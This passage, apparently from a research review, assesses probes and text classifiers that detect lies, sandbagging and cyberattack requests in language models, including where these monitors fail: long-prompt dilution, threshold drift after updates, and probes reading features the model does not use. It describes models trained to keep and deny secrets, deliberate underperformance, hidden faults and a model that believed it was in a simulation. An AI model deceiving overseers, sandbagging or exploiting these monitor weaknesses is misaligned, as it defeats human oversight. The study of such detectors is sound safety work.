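They then tested a different kind of lie by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret, such as assuming that every user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They fitted a new probe for each version so that the probes were not out of date, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy still fell from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for to 0.52 on the trained lies, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe could still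 partly rank the answers, but its threshold barely separated lies from honest answers. A probe that read activations while the model answered the question "did you lie?" did better on the trained lies, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.81 to 0.65.

A language model that read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours the language model, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. Four older models don't write out their reasoning, so it's hard to tell their lies from mistakes. On prompted lies by these models, the result was reversed, with the model that read the transcripts scoring between 0.52 and 0.60 and the Apollo probe between 0.74 and 0.84.

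That is some of the best evidence for looking inside a model, but it has a weakness. The researchers hid the instruction to lie from the reader, but the instruction still affected the activations, so the probe may have partly detected the instruction instead of the lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as characters such as a flat-earther. The Apollo probe separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of 0.86. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the same flat-earther instruction, so that the instruction no longer gave the label away, the AUROC fell to 0.44. A second Apollo probe, trained on role-play stories, fell only from 0.94 to 0.82.

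Another of their tests prompts the model to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compares "(13)", which is true but ignores the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this test, so they mostly rated the false answers as more truthful. This is probably because true answers in the probes' training data also tended to follow instructions.

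von Klinski and colleagues then built a new probe, adding training examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It reached 0.98 on the flat-earther test and its variants with both answers after the same instruction. This is a good result for using theory to choose what a fitted metric learns from. But the researchers can only remove shortcuts they have thought of. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for known shortcuts almost perfectly and still scored 0.17 on the persona answers.

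### New topics and kinds of deception

Many deception probes fail when tested on a different kind of deception. A forum post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, reports tests on five small models. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset used for training, but 0.47 across 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) scored between 0.16 and 0.27. Chance is 0.5, so these probes usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagged ones.

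The activations may still contain the useful information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found that probes for Llama 3.1 8B that used only a few well-chosen principal components of the activations did nearly as well on new data as probes trained on that data. Choosing those components without labels from the new data is difficult. Yoo and Skapars had a language model pick the components that seemed to represent deception in general, which closed 78% of the gap on a test about reporting insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

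Classifiers that read text have similar trouble. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to identify lies in transcripts. Their AUROC was 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training and 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested a classifier that detects sandbagging from numerical summaries of text. It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mix of models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. The failures therefore seem to come from fitting to a narrow set of examples, whether the classifier reads activations or text.

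Some distribution shifts have little effect on a probe's performance. Translation, for example, changes the words of a lie but not the kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe only on English lies, and the probe detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.00, even when the honest and dishonest prompts were equally long.

### Are the examples really deceptive?

A model that was good at deceiving its developers would look honest in every test of its behaviour. The main argument for internal metrics is that its activations might differ from an honest model's even when its text doesn't. But examples of such deception are hard to collect for fitting or checking a probe, because developers can't identify them from behaviour.

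Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve something. They describe three problems. First, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to mislead her. Second, a model that plays a liar may just be following instructions. Third, a prompt may change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is not a lie.

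Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by checking that each secret also influenced the model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked for a translation into French, where the right verb ending can depend on the speaker's gender. The version of Qwen 3.6 27B trained to assume a particular gender did so in 78% of such tasks. That is reasonable evidence that the secret was more than an automatic response. But the check is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies that some method can already detect, which probably makes the test too easy.

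Label errors are common too. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full background information, about 25% of the labels changed. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem in their example of a psychiatrist whose ratings were no better than the test they were meant to validate. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 may predict the labels well without detecting the deception developers worry about.

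This objection applies less to misuse probes, because a cybersecurity expert can usually judge whether a prompt asks for help with an attack without deciding what a model believes.

### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied how cyberattack probes perform when the topic stays the same but the inputs get much longer. They trained most of the probes on prompts and conversations of ordinary length, then tested them on attacks hidden among computer code. Harmless prompts made in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini models that read the text.

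| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
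| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading text | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The formula explains the first row. Suppose each token in a 300-token attack contributes 6 to the sum, and each token of ordinary code contributes −1. The attack alone averages 6. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.998, almost the same as for code without an attack. Using only the highest-scoring tokens prevents this dilution, but a long prompt has so many tokens that a few will often score high by chance. As a compromise, the selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

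This is a mechanistic explanation of how the score fails, and it led to a better probe without any training on long prompts. It doesn't cover how an answered request leads to a successful attack. The improvement didn't extend to every shift. When the harmful intent emerged over several turns of a conversation, the selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%, although the probe's training data included such conversations.

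Overall, the selected probe had a slightly higher error rate (2.6%) than the two larger Gemini models, Flash (2.0%) and Pro (2.2%), on a measure that heavily penalises flagging ordinary prompts. However, the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the most uncertain 8% gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide. For a company that has to check every request, low cost may be a better reason to use probes than any special insight they give into the model.

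### After a model update

A probe is fitted to one version of a model, and a new version may use the same activations differently. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted probes to two small models, changed the models and tested the old probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while ordinary fine-tuning did so in about 43%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect whether a model should refuse.

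Retrained probes recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still there. Duan also tried using unlabeled texts to align the new model's activations with the old ones. This repaired all 111 failing cases tested.

A model update can change a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while barely affecting how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied 16 public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in the old model, then kept both the probe and the threshold fixed. In the new model, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any comparison, and Duan's criteria would have passed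 every probe.

For example, if the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags 15% of harmless prompts. The ranking of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't change, because all the scores rose by the same amount.

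This error is easy to fix. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine comparisons of their first phase. Measuring how many attacks the probe now misses requires labelled harmful prompts.

A new model does not always need a new probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) represents each activation by its similarity to the activations for a shared set of reference examples. A probe trained this way on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance, though even the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682.

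*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested 30 pairs of models and found that a closer match between their activations didn't necessarily make probes transfer better, so a developer who finds a good match still needs some labelled examples from the new model.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Suppose one activation equals s + n and a second equals n, where s is 1 for a lie and −1 for a true statement, and n is irrelevant noise. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to get s, so it gives the second as large a weight as the first, although the second has nothing to do with lying. If an update then shifts only the second activation, the probe's score changes without any change in the model's honesty.

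*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form. The best weights for a linear probe are

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Σ describes how the activations vary together within a class. The correction for shared variation makes w a better classifier, but it also means that w can point in a different direction from Δμ.

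Researchers can find out what a model uses by intervening on its activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove a feature and check how the model behaves without it. Borsboom's causal account of validity calls for these experiments.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) ran an ablation experiment on an existing truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how much they mattered for the model's own output. The two rankings had only about 12% overlap and a correlation of 0.10.

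Finally, they removed equally large groups of features and checked that the model still wrote coherently. Removing features that the probe shared with the model changed the output in up to 27% of cases. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6%, and removing random ones in 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's score. So a developer who lowered the score by suppressing them could easily conclude that the model had become more truthful, even though its answers had barely changed.

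The result also shows that some of the probe's features affected the model's behaviour. Even those features left the output unchanged in at least 73% of cases, perhaps because the model can reach the same answer in other ways.

Other experiments show that the effect of changing a direction depends on the property it represents. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction associated with a language reliably changed the language a model wrote in. Removing the direction did not completely erase the language, so other factors also contributed to it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), by contrast, adding small amounts of a direction that perfectly identified true answers had no consistent effect. The model never answered truthfully in that setting before the intervention, so the test could have detected only an increase in truthfulness. As *Representation Without Control*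 (2026) points out, a variable that can be read from activations can't necessarily be used to control behaviour.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) built this causal requirement into probes by restricting them to directions that strongly affect the model's later computation. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The small loss in accuracy makes such probes practical, but better steering isn't evidence that they will stay accurate after a shift, and Nastl and Hardt's causal features also proved less stable than expected.

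### From a feature to a failure rate

Even a feature that clearly causes lying would supply only part of a mechanistic metric. Suppose researchers found one that becomes active in 1 in 10,000 coding tasks. When it is active, the model hides a fault 30% of the time, and reviewers miss 20% of the hidden faults. The chain gives

0.0001 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.000006

or six undetected faults per million tasks. Interventions could test the second step, because suppressing the feature should make the model hide fewer faults. After an update, the developer could measure each step again and see which had changed.

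No one has calculated such a chain in these studies, and it would cover only harm that involves lying. A perfect lie detector might have flagged nothing in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept reasoning that it was in a simulation.
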